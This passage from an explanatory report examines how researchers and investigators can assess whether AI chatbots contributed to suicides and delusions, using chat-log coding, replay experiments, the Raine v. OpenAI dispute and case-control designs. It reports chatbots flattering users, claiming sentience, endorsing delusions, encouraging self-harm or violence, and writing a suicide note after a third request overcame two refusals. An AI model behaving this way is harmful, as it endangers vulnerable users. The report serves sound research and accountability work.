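Despite that average, agreement on some codes was very poor. On whether the chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, kappa was only 0.08 between the model and the researchers, and only 0.45 among the researchers themselves. An expert who used the model's count for that code would be relying on labels that matched the researchers' little more often than chance.

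For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts. Their check removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, so 69 is best read as a minimum.

The main results describe conversations that had gone badly wrong:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages.
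- The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages, and ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent.
- After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2 percent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent.
- After a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent.

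Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17 percent, apparently confusing it with the rate of discouraging it. The share of chatbot messages that flatter or affirm the user is above 70 percent in one place and above 80 percent in another, and the number of users who expressed romantic interest is given as both 15 and all 19. These errors don't change the general picture, but anyone who wanted to cite the numbers at an inquest would need to check them against the data.

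Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. A chatbot that professes love may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to reach that point. The logs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The larger limitation is selection bias. Every participant or family believed a chatbot had done harm, and the team then discarded logs without delusions. The study therefore cannot show how often long use of a chatbot leads to delusions, or whether these chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter others. Few participants supplied a diagnosis or other health information, and only four gave their age and sex.

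For someone investigating a single death, the list of codes is probably more useful than the percentages. Two readers could apply the same definitions to the dead person's log and report how often they agreed, which is better than an expert's summary of what "stood out". But Moore and colleagues warn that the codes describe a conversation and cannot be used to classify it as delusional, since several of the behaviours also occur in harmless chats.

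### How much a machine can read

Bowen Wan's transcripts contain more than 270,000 messages, about 70 percent as many as the entire collection from those 19 people. One reader spending ten seconds on each message would need 750 hours. Investigators cannot avoid using some software in a case like hers, but they have to decide which tasks to give it.

Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, tested whether a language model could identify topics in interviews. They used transcripts of 38 two-hour interviews with people bereaved by suicide, in which researchers had already marked 2,666 passages by topic. They ran Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on an offline server so the interviews never left their control. For each topic, they gave the model a definition, one passage that fitted and one that did not, then asked whether the topic appeared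 in a new passage.

When the researchers gave the model a ready-made passage, it was right 84 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. When it had to find the relevant passages in a whole transcript, accuracy fell to 67 percent. An investigator with a raw log faces the harder task, because the relevant passages haven't been picked out.

The model did best on concrete matters, such as whether the person had left a farewell note. It did worst on the person's behaviour in the last months (kappa 0.24) and earlier talk of suicide (kappa 0.28), the subjects that matter most in a chatbot case. Most of its errors were false alarms, even though it was instructed to assume a topic was absent unless the text proved otherwise. Two researchers rated about 80 percent of its summaries as adequate or good, but some contained details that nobody had mentioned in the interview.

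Balt and colleagues recommend that a researcher review the model's coding and do the interpretation. For a long chat log, software could find candidate passages, and people could read all of those plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how much the software missed. If every statement in a summary points to a dated message, invented details are easy to catch.

### Replaying the conversation

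An investigator can also use a log to run an experiment, feeding the person's messages to a chatbot again to see how it replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *DelusionEval*, using conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm.

The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589 in which they had confirmed a behaviour of interest. For each user message, they gave a new model the original conversation up to that point and had it generate the next reply. They used a second model, GPT-5.1, to check whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They then returned to the original transcript for the user's next message, so the new model's reply never became part of the conversation.

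All the models tested showed less delusional content, less flattery and less facilitation of harm than the original replies. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0 percent in the original transcripts. Newer models were not always better, though. GPT-4-turbo, which came before GPT-4o, produced delusional content 32.3 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so about half the time. But GPT-4-turbo discouraged harm in only 13.2 percent of the relevant cases. A family could cite GPT-4-turbo's lower rate of delusional content as a sign that GPT-4o was a step backwards, and the company could cite the older model's low rate of discouraging harm to argue that it was not.

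When the researchers placed another 350 messages of the real conversation before a stretch, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. OpenAI has likewise acknowledged that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Replaying only the last page of a dead person's log could therefore make the product look safer than it was.

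The most instructive result for an investigator came from rerunning GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. It produced delusional content in 50.3 percent of cases, against 86.2 percent in the transcripts, and facilitated harm in 6.7 percent, against 11.7 percent. Part of the drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked those stretches for their bad replies and a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a second attempt will often be milder. Moore and colleagues also suggest that the replay lacked some of what shaped the original replies, such as the company's hidden instructions, memories from other conversations or the exact version of the model.

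So a replay can produce a milder reply even if the log is authentic and the original reply was typical. To find out whether it was typical, an investigator would have to run the same passage many times on the same version of the chatbot, with the same memory and settings. If 90 replies in 100 urged the person to get help, the one they received was unusually bad, but if only ten did, it was typical of the product. *DelusionEval* tested each model only once per message, which is reasonable for an average over thousands of messages but gives little information about any one of them.

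A perfect replay of a chat log could show that another model, or the same one on another attempt, would have answered differently. Investigators still would not know what the person would have typed next, let alone whether they would have lived, because the person's messages are fixed and each one responds to something the original chatbot wrote.

### The exact product

Researchers usually test models through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel for software developers that bypasses the consumer app. The company may add its own instructions, filters and crisis messages to the app. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026 they put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each through the API and 100 times through the public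 website. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer.

The models directly answered the highest-risk questions 24.8 percent of the time through the API and 4.6 percent of the time through the website. For questions one risk level lower, the figures were 80.1 and 48.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude directly answered one very-high-risk question on all 100 attempts through the API and on none through the website.

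Replaying a conversation through the API might therefore make a product seem far more dangerous than the one the person had used. It can also make a product seem safer. Google's Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often on its website than through the API overall. In the item-by-item results, ChatGPT answered the six riskiest questions directly once in 600 attempts through the API and 35 times in 600 through the website. These numbers are small, but ChatGPT is the product in most of the lawsuits, and a correction based on the average of five models would have adjusted its API results for those questions in the wrong direction.

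Cantor and colleagues asked single questions, with memory switched off where possible, so their results do not carry over to someone months into a conversation. Direct answers are not always harmful either, since advice to call a crisis line counts as a direct answer when the user has asked for advice. The experiment does show that "GPT-4o said this" is an incomplete description of the evidence, so an investigator should record the app, the model version, the date and the settings, including any memory. These details are often hard to recover afterwards. For nine of the 19 users in the study of delusional spirals, the researchers could not work out which model had replied.

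### One transcript, two readings

Two parties can reach opposite conclusions from the same chat log, as the dispute over Adam Raine's death shows. His parents' lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports a court filing in which OpenAI said that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

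The family gives its numbers in the *First Amended Complaint*, and OpenAI gives its own in its answer in court. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports another count by The Washington Post, which received the account data from the family's lawyers.

| Count | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Raine | Family's complaint | Whether he was stating a plan, describing a fear or asking a question |
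| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | Family's complaint | How many were warnings or referrals to help |
| 377 messages flagged for self-harm | Family's complaint | How serious they were: 196 scored 50 percent confidence or less |
| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI | What else the same replies contained |
| 74 warnings against suicide | The Washington Post | Whether a warning is the same thing as a referral |

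The American crisis line's full name is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that gives the name could count in the family's total as a mention of suicide and in OpenAI's as a referral. A hundred such replies would make up about 8 percent of the 1,275 mentions. ChatGPT also tends to write more than its users, so it would probably use most words on a shared subject more often than they do. The complaint's point that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did is therefore weaker than it sounds.

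The complaint also reports that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that his use grew over roughly the same period from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. If "a few dozen" means about 30, both figures grew about tenfold, and the share of messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. More messages about self-harm are alarming in themselves, but an investigator would have to read the conversations to find out whether they were becoming darker.

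The automatic scores are no more reliable. According to the complaint, an image that Raine uploaded in his last hours, which plainly showed preparation for suicide, scored 0 percent for self-harm. The family presents this as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but it is equally a reason not to use the same scores to measure how much danger he was in.

OpenAI's count of referrals has the opposite weakness, because it treats a reply that urged him to call someone and stopped there the same as one that gave a number and then carried on with what he had asked for. Both sides agree that there were many referrals, and a press report in the AI Incident Database describes his father finding helpline messages "again and again" in the chat. But the family alleges that ChatGPT typically expressed concern and then continued the discussion. If that is right, the number of referrals is a poor measure of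 how protective the replies were overall.

The two sides also largely agree that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. The complaint quotes a message telling the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the danger came from elsewhere. His family argues that the message should have prompted an emergency response, and alleges that ChatGPT instead told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write a note. The log is good evidence that he sent the message in April 2025, but much weaker evidence of what he felt at 11, years before the log began. To establish that, an investigator needs medical records and accounts from people who knew him then.

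OpenAI also argues that he misused the product. The transcript can show what he typed when the chatbot declined to answer, and whether the chatbot itself had suggested a way around the refusal. But whether that amounts to misuse depends partly on what the company should have expected of a 16-year-old, which can't be settled from the transcript.

Each side accuses the other of a distorted reading. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that OpenAI was disingenuously trying to shift liability, and pointed to what ChatGPT wrote on the last night. OpenAI's objection about context has some merit, because the family's amended complaint quotes one of the chatbot's final replies twice,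 and the version in the opening pages omits a qualification that appears in the later one. The later version is not reassuring either, and it also has gaps.

A better analysis would start from each message in which Raine disclosed suicidal thoughts and code the chatbot's reply as a whole, recording whether it referred him to help and whether it also supplied information or approval. It would also record what he wrote next and whether he said that he had contacted anyone. Two teams, one chosen by each side, could code the same sample from the full log and publish every disagreement. They might well still disagree about how much the chatbot mattered, but they would be judging the same replies.

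### What people type and what they mean

Even a complete log doesn't show whether users meant what they typed. Users write fiction with chatbots, act out scenes and type alarming things to see what will happen. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to make the software separate role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes. Role-play may also become sincere over time. One participant in their study began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A reader who labelled the whole log "role-play" based on its first month would have missed the change.

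Chatbots can make the same mistake. In *DelusionEval*, one model, Alibaba's Qwen, often justified its replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. An investigator should therefore be wary of judging from the chatbot's replies whether the user was serious. It is better to look for effects outside the conversation, such as a purchase, a journey or a message to a friend about the same belief.

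People also leave things out of their chats. They may confide in a chatbot about despair but not about drinking, or stop mentioning suicide once they notice that the word brings up a helpline message. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), several of whom are psychiatrists, write in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that their highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. They add that two people can write similar sentences in very different states of mind. If the last week of a log is calm, the person may have been recovering, or may have decided to end their life and no longer wanted to discuss it.

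Gaps in the log are just as ambiguous. Four days without messages could mean a holiday, a hospital stay or a switch to another chatbot. Investigators could quickly find out which from a phone bill or a family member, but not from rereading the log.

### Trajectories and last messages

An investigator has to read the last messages in the log closely, because they can show whether the person was asking for help, what they expected to happen and whether the chatbot encouraged them at the worst moment. But they are a poor basis for judging months of conversation.

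Morrin and colleagues make this argument about safety tests, most of which score a single reply or the end of a short scripted exchange. They argue that risk often builds gradually, and that harm can develop through lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a life that narrows around the chatbot, even when no single reply looks unsafe. They want testers to record when a worrying sign first appears, whether the chatbot challenges or confirms a false belief, and how long the effect of any safety message lasts. They cite a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable.

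An investigator can take the same approach to a death, marking the first mention of suicide, the first referral to help, the first time the person dismissed a referral, and each sharp rise in daily use. Events from the interviews and changes to the product go on the same timeline. Changes in the chatbot's replies also matter, and a single message would not reveal them. For example, a chatbot might dispute a user's delusion in January and endorse it in March.

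The danger in reading this way is that someone who knows about the death will see a decline leading up to it, and ordinary complaints about school will start to look like warnings. One remedy is to give the coders excerpts from the log in random order, with the dates removed and the final days held back, mixed with excerpts from living users' logs. If their ratings still worsen as the death approaches, the investigator has reasonable evidence that the conversations deteriorated, but cannot tell from the ratings whether the chatbot was driving the deterioration or responding to it.

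## The case for comparison groups

An investigator with a complete chat log and several honest informants still knows about only one person. To determine how the chatbot affected that person, the investigator would need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is to compare a group of people who used a chatbot with a similar group who did not. On this view, even the best-documented single death cannot show what chatbots do, because chatbots are now so widely used that many people who die will have used one by coincidence.

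### How many deaths coincidence would produce

OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, a figure that CTV News dates to late February 2026. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone's risk, and that its users die by suicide at about the same rate as everyone else, rounded to 9 per 100,000 a year. The expected number of suicides among weekly users is then:

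900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 a year

If ChatGPT's 900 million users died by suicide at the global rate, there would be about 80,000 deaths a year, or 220 a day. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly users, which would raise the estimate to 90,000 a year. The assumption about the suicide rate is shaky, because ChatGPT's users probably differ from the world's population in age, income and country. At half the global rate, the estimate for 900 million users would be about 40,000 a year.

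Many of these people would leave logs full of recipes and homework, but some would have talked about suicide. If one in 20 had done so, about 4,000 families a year could find an alarming conversation, even if ChatGPT had affected nobody. The one in 20 is a guess, but it shows that the existence of such a log proves little. In December 2025, Speaking of Suicide counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023. The gap between 11 and 81,000 doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, because hardly anyone has checked whether a chatbot played a part in the other deaths.

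The calculation is based on the assumption that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide, so it cannot show that this is true. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1 percent, the number of deaths would change by about 810 a year. That change would not be visible in global totals. The World Health Organization's estimate of annual suicides worldwide rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

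OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applies this rate to 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. Even if all of the roughly 1,560 suicides expected in a week came from this group, more than 99.8 percent of the group would survive the week. A log that looks like a clear warning after a death therefore resembles the logs of many people who are still alive.

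The 0.15 percent is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the conversations. Even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of something this rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of users, those errors would equal two thirds of the reported figure. Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT made these people's thoughts worse, eased them or had no effect.

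Therapists' patients are a useful comparison group. The website Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which roughly 10 percent of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. With almost 50,000 suicides a year in the United States, that is about 5,000 people. People see therapists when they are already in trouble, so few would conclude that therapy caused these deaths. Stacey Freedenthal, the social worker who runs the site, argues that some deaths among chatbot users should also be expected, but adds that this does not excuse a company whose product is reckless or negligent.

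### Cases, controls and the odds ratio

A *case-control study* of suicide compares people who died, the *cases*, with similar people who did not, the *controls*, to see how many in each group had an earlier exposure. In a psychological autopsy, researchers learn about the exposure from informants and records. The design suits rare outcomes. If researchers instead followed 100,000 chatbot users for a year, they could expect only about nine suicides.

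Suppose a study covers 100 suicides and 100 living controls. It defines heavy use as more than two hours a day with a chatbot in the month before the death, or in the same month for a control. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Heavy users among suicides | Heavy users among controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.04 |
| People with earlier depression | 24 of 60 | 8 of 20 | 1.00 |
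| People without earlier depression | 4 of 40 | 8 of 80 | 1.00 |

The *odds* of heavy use in each group are the number of heavy users divided by the number of other people. In the top row they are 28 ÷ 72, or 0.39, among the suicides and 16 ÷ 84, or 0.19, among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives the *odds ratio*, 2.04. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 would suggest heavy users were less likely to die by suicide. Because suicide is rare, the ratio is close to the relative risk, so heavy users in this example appear to have about twice the risk of other people. Whether a doubled risk helps explain one particular death is a separate question about the standard of cause.

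But the doubling disappears in the lower rows, which separate people by whether they had earlier depression. Among those who did, 40 percent of both the suicides and the controls were heavy users. Among those who did not, 10 percent of both groups were. Depression made people more likely to use a chatbot heavily and also more likely to die, so heavy use and suicide were correlated although neither caused the other. An investigator could not see this by examining any one of the 28 heavy users who died.

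Researchers have to measure depression as it was before heavy chatbot use began. If a chatbot deepened someone's depression and the study adjusted for how depressed that person was at the end, the adjustment would hide part of the harm.

Studies also need to be large. The 95 percent confidence interval for the top row (roughly the range of odds ratios compatible with the data) runs from about 1.0 to 4.1. If 20 percent of controls were heavy users and the true odds ratio was 1.5, researchers would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the association.

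### Who the controls should be

Controls can be living people or people who died of something other than suicide, and the 2022 meta-analysis *Risk factors for suicide in adults* accepted studies of either kind. The Seville study *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* compared 412 suicides with 182 other sudden deaths, mostly from natural causes, and invited the families in both groups in the same way. The advantage of comparing suicides with other deaths is that all the informants have been bereaved.

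*The case for case–control studies in the field of suicide prevention* warns against using people who died in accidents as controls. Controls should come from the population that produced the cases, and people who die young in accidents are not typical of it. Poverty, for example, raises the risk of both suicide and accidental death, so comparing the two groups can make poverty look unrelated to suicide. One psychological autopsy study that used accident deaths as controls found no difference in unemployment between the groups. Chatbot use could raise the same problem. If people who talk to a chatbot until 4 a.m. are also more likely to crash a car the next day, heavy users will be overrepresented among the accident deaths, and the link between chatbot use and suicide will look weaker than it is.

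Living controls avoid this but create another problem, because they can usually speak for themselves. *Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* reports interviews with living young people as well as relatives, and acknowledges the resulting "asymmetry of informants", a term from David Brent. A living student can describe his midnight conversations with a chatbot, but a dead student's mother may not know there were any. A study that compared their answers would undercount chatbot use among the dead. *The validity of proxy-based data on loneliness in suicide research*, a study in rural China, used two informants for every person in both groups, even though the controls were alive. A chatbot study could do the same and also obtain account records for both groups.

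Researchers usually *match* controls to cases on characteristics such as age and sex, which affect suicide risk and probably chatbot use too. In Cork, Arensman and colleagues planned to recruit controls of the same gender and age group from the practice of the dead person's family doctor. *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide* reports that this was difficult, partly because one of the region's three coroners withdrew consent to approach families, which affected over a third of the suicides. Many coroners' files also did not name the family doctor. The team recruited 53 controls.

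Researchers can also match controls too closely. If each control were the dead person's best friend, the two might well use the same apps for the same number of hours, and the researchers would find little difference because they had chosen people who were alike.

A chatbot study would benefit from a second control group, made up of living users who had also discussed suicide with a chatbot. The meta-analysis reasonably excluded studies with high-risk controls, such as psychiatric patients, because its purpose was to find how people who die by suicide differ from the general population. But only this second group could show whether the people who died had received worse replies than other suicidal users.

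### Suicides and accidents among Norwegian children

*Suicide or accident?* (Freuchen, Kjelsberg and Grøholt, 2012) compared suicides with accident deaths among Norwegians under 16. Norway's statistics office had recorded 91 suicides in this age group between 1993 and 2004, and the parents of 42 of these children agreed to take part. The researchers also recruited the parents of 42 children aged 10 to 15 who had died in accidents. The same psychiatrist interviewed both groups of parents.

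| Reported experience | Suicides | Accident deaths | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of someone or something important | 21 (50%) | 7 (17%) | 5.0 (1.8 to 13.8) |
| Conflict with parents, school, friends or others | 24 (59%) | 5 (12%) | 10.4 (3.4 to 32.1) |
| Bullying | 12 (29%) | 6 (14%) | 2.4 (0.8 to 7.2) |
| Interest in the topic of suicide | 19 (46%) | 1 (2%) | 35.4 (4.4 to 282.4) |

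The figures on bullying show what a comparison group adds. Someone investigating one of those 12 suicides could easily have presented bullying as the explanation, but one in seven of the children who died in accidents had been bullied too. With only 42 deaths in each group, the interval is wide. It includes 1 and extends to 7.2, so the study cannot rule out either that bullying made no difference or that it had a large effect.

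The evidence on conflict is stronger. In 16 of the 24 cases the child died within hours of the conflict, although the parents had thought most of the conflicts were minor. Researchers studying chatbots would have to ask about such events, or they might mistake the effect of a family argument for the effect of the last chatbot conversation.

The odds ratio of 35.4 for interest in suicide should be interpreted with more caution. The interviews took place from 2007 to 2009, at least two years and sometimes more than a decade after the deaths. Parents whose child had died by suicide had probably spent those years going over every remark about death, while the other parents had no reason to. The researchers also had police reports for 91 percent of the suicides but only 67 percent of the accidents. Fewer than half of the families they approached took part.

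They then checked the official labels by scoring each child on a 17-point index of risk factors and re-examining the 11 suicides that scored 3 or lower and the nine accidents that scored 3 or higher. They judged all nine accidents to be correctly labelled, but about four of the suicides were open to question. Official statistics may therefore have slightly overcounted suicides at this age, contrary to the common suspicion that many are recorded as accidents. Wrong labels mix the two groups being compared, which usually makes real differences look smaller.

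### Comparing a person with their own past

Two people who match in age, sex and diagnosis still differ in ways nobody has measured. The *case-crossover design* avoids much of this problem by comparing each person with themselves at an earlier time. Epidemiologists use it to study whether triggers such as heavy exertion set off heart attacks. For a suicide, researchers would compare a *hazard window*, perhaps the last three days of life, with a *reference window*, such as the same weekdays four weeks earlier. The person's childhood, sex and long-standing illnesses are the same in both windows, so they cannot explain a difference between the windows.

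Only people whose exposure differed between the hazard window and the reference window contribute to the result. In a hypothetical set of 50 suicides with complete chat logs, 18 people talked to a chatbot through the night only during the hazard window, six did so only during the reference window, and the other 26 had the same exposure in both. The odds ratio is 18 ÷ 6, or 3.

Chat logs suit this design much better than interviews because their timestamps are as exact for the reference window as for the person's last days. Researchers could also use the logs to define the exposure more narrowly, for example as a reply that approved of the person's wish to die.

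The design is poor at detecting the gradual harm that Morrin and colleagues describe. If a chatbot had been making someone worse for two months, both windows would fall inside that period and the comparison might show nothing. An earlier reference window would help, but many people's chatbot use is growing anyway, so those who died would tend to show heavier use in their last days even if the chatbot were harmless. Researchers could measure that growth among living users over the same dates and adjust for it.

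### When distress comes first

Comparing people with their own past also does not account for rising distress. Someone who loses a job on Monday may talk to a chatbot until dawn on Wednesday and die on Friday. The log would show a jump in use just before the death whether the chatbot had contributed to it, had no effect or had delayed it by a day. This problem is called *reverse causation*, because the condition that leads to the outcome also produces the supposed cause.

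There is good reason to expect that people already in distress are more likely to turn to chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, a link mediated by people's wish for company and escape. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a national survey of young Americans, found that those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of seeking a chatbot's advice as those who had not.

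Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason, given by 62.4 percent, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person. According to a leading theory of suicide, the belief that one is a burden to others contributes to the wish to die. The same belief might therefore lead some people both to chatbots and to suicide, which could make suicide more common among users even if chatbots played no part. Relatives could not easily tell an interviewer about this belief, because it would also have kept the person from confiding in them.

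Researchers need to measure distress and chatbot use repeatedly to tell whether chatbot use worsens distress or distress leads to chatbot use. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, report that no prospective study has examined how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk. They suggest following high-risk adolescents, for example from a psychiatric ward, and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. The researchers could link the answers to time-stamped chat transcripts. If suicidal thoughts usually rose after certain kinds of conversation, and not before them, that would be evidence against reverse causation. However, the study would measure suicidal thoughts and attempts rather than deaths, because even a large sample would contain very few deaths.

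### What the evidence shows so far

No published study appears to compare chatbot use between people who died by suicide and controls. In the nearest record-based study, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of 53,974 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found notes suggesting possible harm in 38 patients, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or for company.

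These numbers cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots and the study did not compare outcomes between users and non-users. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, nevertheless says that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That may be sensible advice from a psychiatrist, but the records alone do not establish that chatbots are risky for these patients.

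The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that hours of use may be the wrong measure. Just over half of the respondents said that a chatbot had at some point encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1 percent among those without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7 percent among those with them, and 90.5 percent among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. The share was almost unrelated to how often people used chatbots. If so, a case-control study that recorded only hours could miss the harm. But the respondents judged the replies themselves, and people in a worse state may get different replies or remember them differently.

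About three quarters of the same respondents found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3.0 percent found them harmful that often. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Respondents whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These findings about referrals are another reason to distrust a simple count of them, such as OpenAI's in the Raine case.

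In surveys, young people also report both help and harm from chatbots. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 91.7 percent of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rated it somewhat or very helpful. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves.

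Speaking of Suicide describes an anonymous software engineer who showed ChatGPT her suicide note and credits its reply with saving her life. Investigations limited to deaths miss cases like hers, while surveys miss people who died after a harmful conversation. A fair comparison has to include both deaths and averted suicides, and it could find that chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

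### What a single case can still show

Studies with comparison groups measure an average effect, which can hide harms that are offset by benefits. If chatbots contributed to 500 suicides in a year and prevented 500 others, even a perfect study would find no net effect. Yet the companies running the chatbots might have been able to prevent the first 500 deaths without losing the benefit to anyone else. To do so, they would have to know what went wrong in particular conversations.

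Investigators can identify some faults from a chat log without a control group. NPR reports that ChatGPT refused to write Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note the first two times she asked and wrote it the third time. OpenAI could test how often repeated requests overcome a refusal, and correct the fault, without establishing whether the note made a difference to her death. The company told NPR that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments and that its safeguards are designed to handle harmful requests safely.

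Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have confided more in her friend, her therapist or her parents, and "might be alive today". The chat log cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. But comparing suicidal people who confide in a chatbot with similar people who do not could at least show whether the first group confide less in other people.

A single case is most convincing when other research has already established the mechanism. Doctors knew that stopping an epilepsy drug could be dangerous long before Bowen Wan asked ChatGPT about hers, so an investigator does not need to study a group of chatbot users to establish that danger. No comparable research shows that months of flattering replies can lead to suicide. In a case that depends on that claim, researchers can use the chat log to identify a possible mechanism and decide which replies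 to count, but they need a comparison group to find out whether people who receive such replies die more often.

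## How far bereaved informants can be trusted

To judge what a chatbot contributed to a death, an investigator has to know how the person was before they started using it, which usually means asking relatives. Case-control studies also depend on relatives' answers when they adjust for earlier depression. Researchers were debating whether such answers are reliable long before people began confiding in chatbots.

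### The case against diagnosis by proxy

*Psychological Autopsy Studies as Diagnostic Tools* (2012), by the Norwegian suicide researcher Heidi Hjelmeland and her colleagues, is the best-known attack on the method. It disputes the claim that 90 percent or more of people who die by suicide have a mental disorder. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from diagnoses that researchers made by questioning a few relatives or friends after the death, sometimes years later. The paper examines the questions used to make these diagnoses and concludes that another person cannot reliably answer most of them.

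To diagnose depression, for example, a psychiatrist asks whether the patient has felt worthless, lost pleasure in things or had trouble concentrating, and whether this has lasted most of the day, nearly every day, for two weeks. A husband may know that his wife stopped eating and woke at four, but he can only guess how worthless she felt. The interviewer still has to record that symptom as present or absent. Two psychiatrists may then agree perfectly on the diagnosis because both are working from his guess.

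If bereaved relatives tend to make the same mistake, combining many studies makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. This limitation applies to the meta-analysis *Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides*, which accepted diagnoses based on interviews with informants, or on official records that contained such interviews.

Hjelmeland and her colleagues wanted researchers to stop using psychological autopsies to make diagnoses. They recommended interviewing a fairly large number of people about each suicide and analysing their stories in light of each person's relationship with the deceased. The aim is to understand what the death meant and the circumstances that led to it. Rasmussen and Dieserud took this approach in *Experiences of the bereaved in connection with the suicide of young men*, with 61 in-depth interviews about ten deaths. About six people spoke about each man, so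 their accounts can be compared. A disagreement between his mother and his girlfriend is informative, because he may have shown them different sides of himself.

This approach suits some of the questions in a chatbot case, such as why someone preferred a program to a friend. But the original objection still applies, because a mother can't observe what a chatbot meant to her son, just as she can't observe how worthless he felt. An investigator also can't drop the question of earlier illness, because companies raise it in their defence, as OpenAI has in the Raine case.

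The argument has continued in Norway. In *Misvisende om selvmordsforebygging* ("Misleading about suicide prevention"), Hjelmeland, Knizek and Rasmussen (2020) accused researchers at the national suicide research centre of presenting misleading or plainly wrong claims as facts.

### Testing informants against the person

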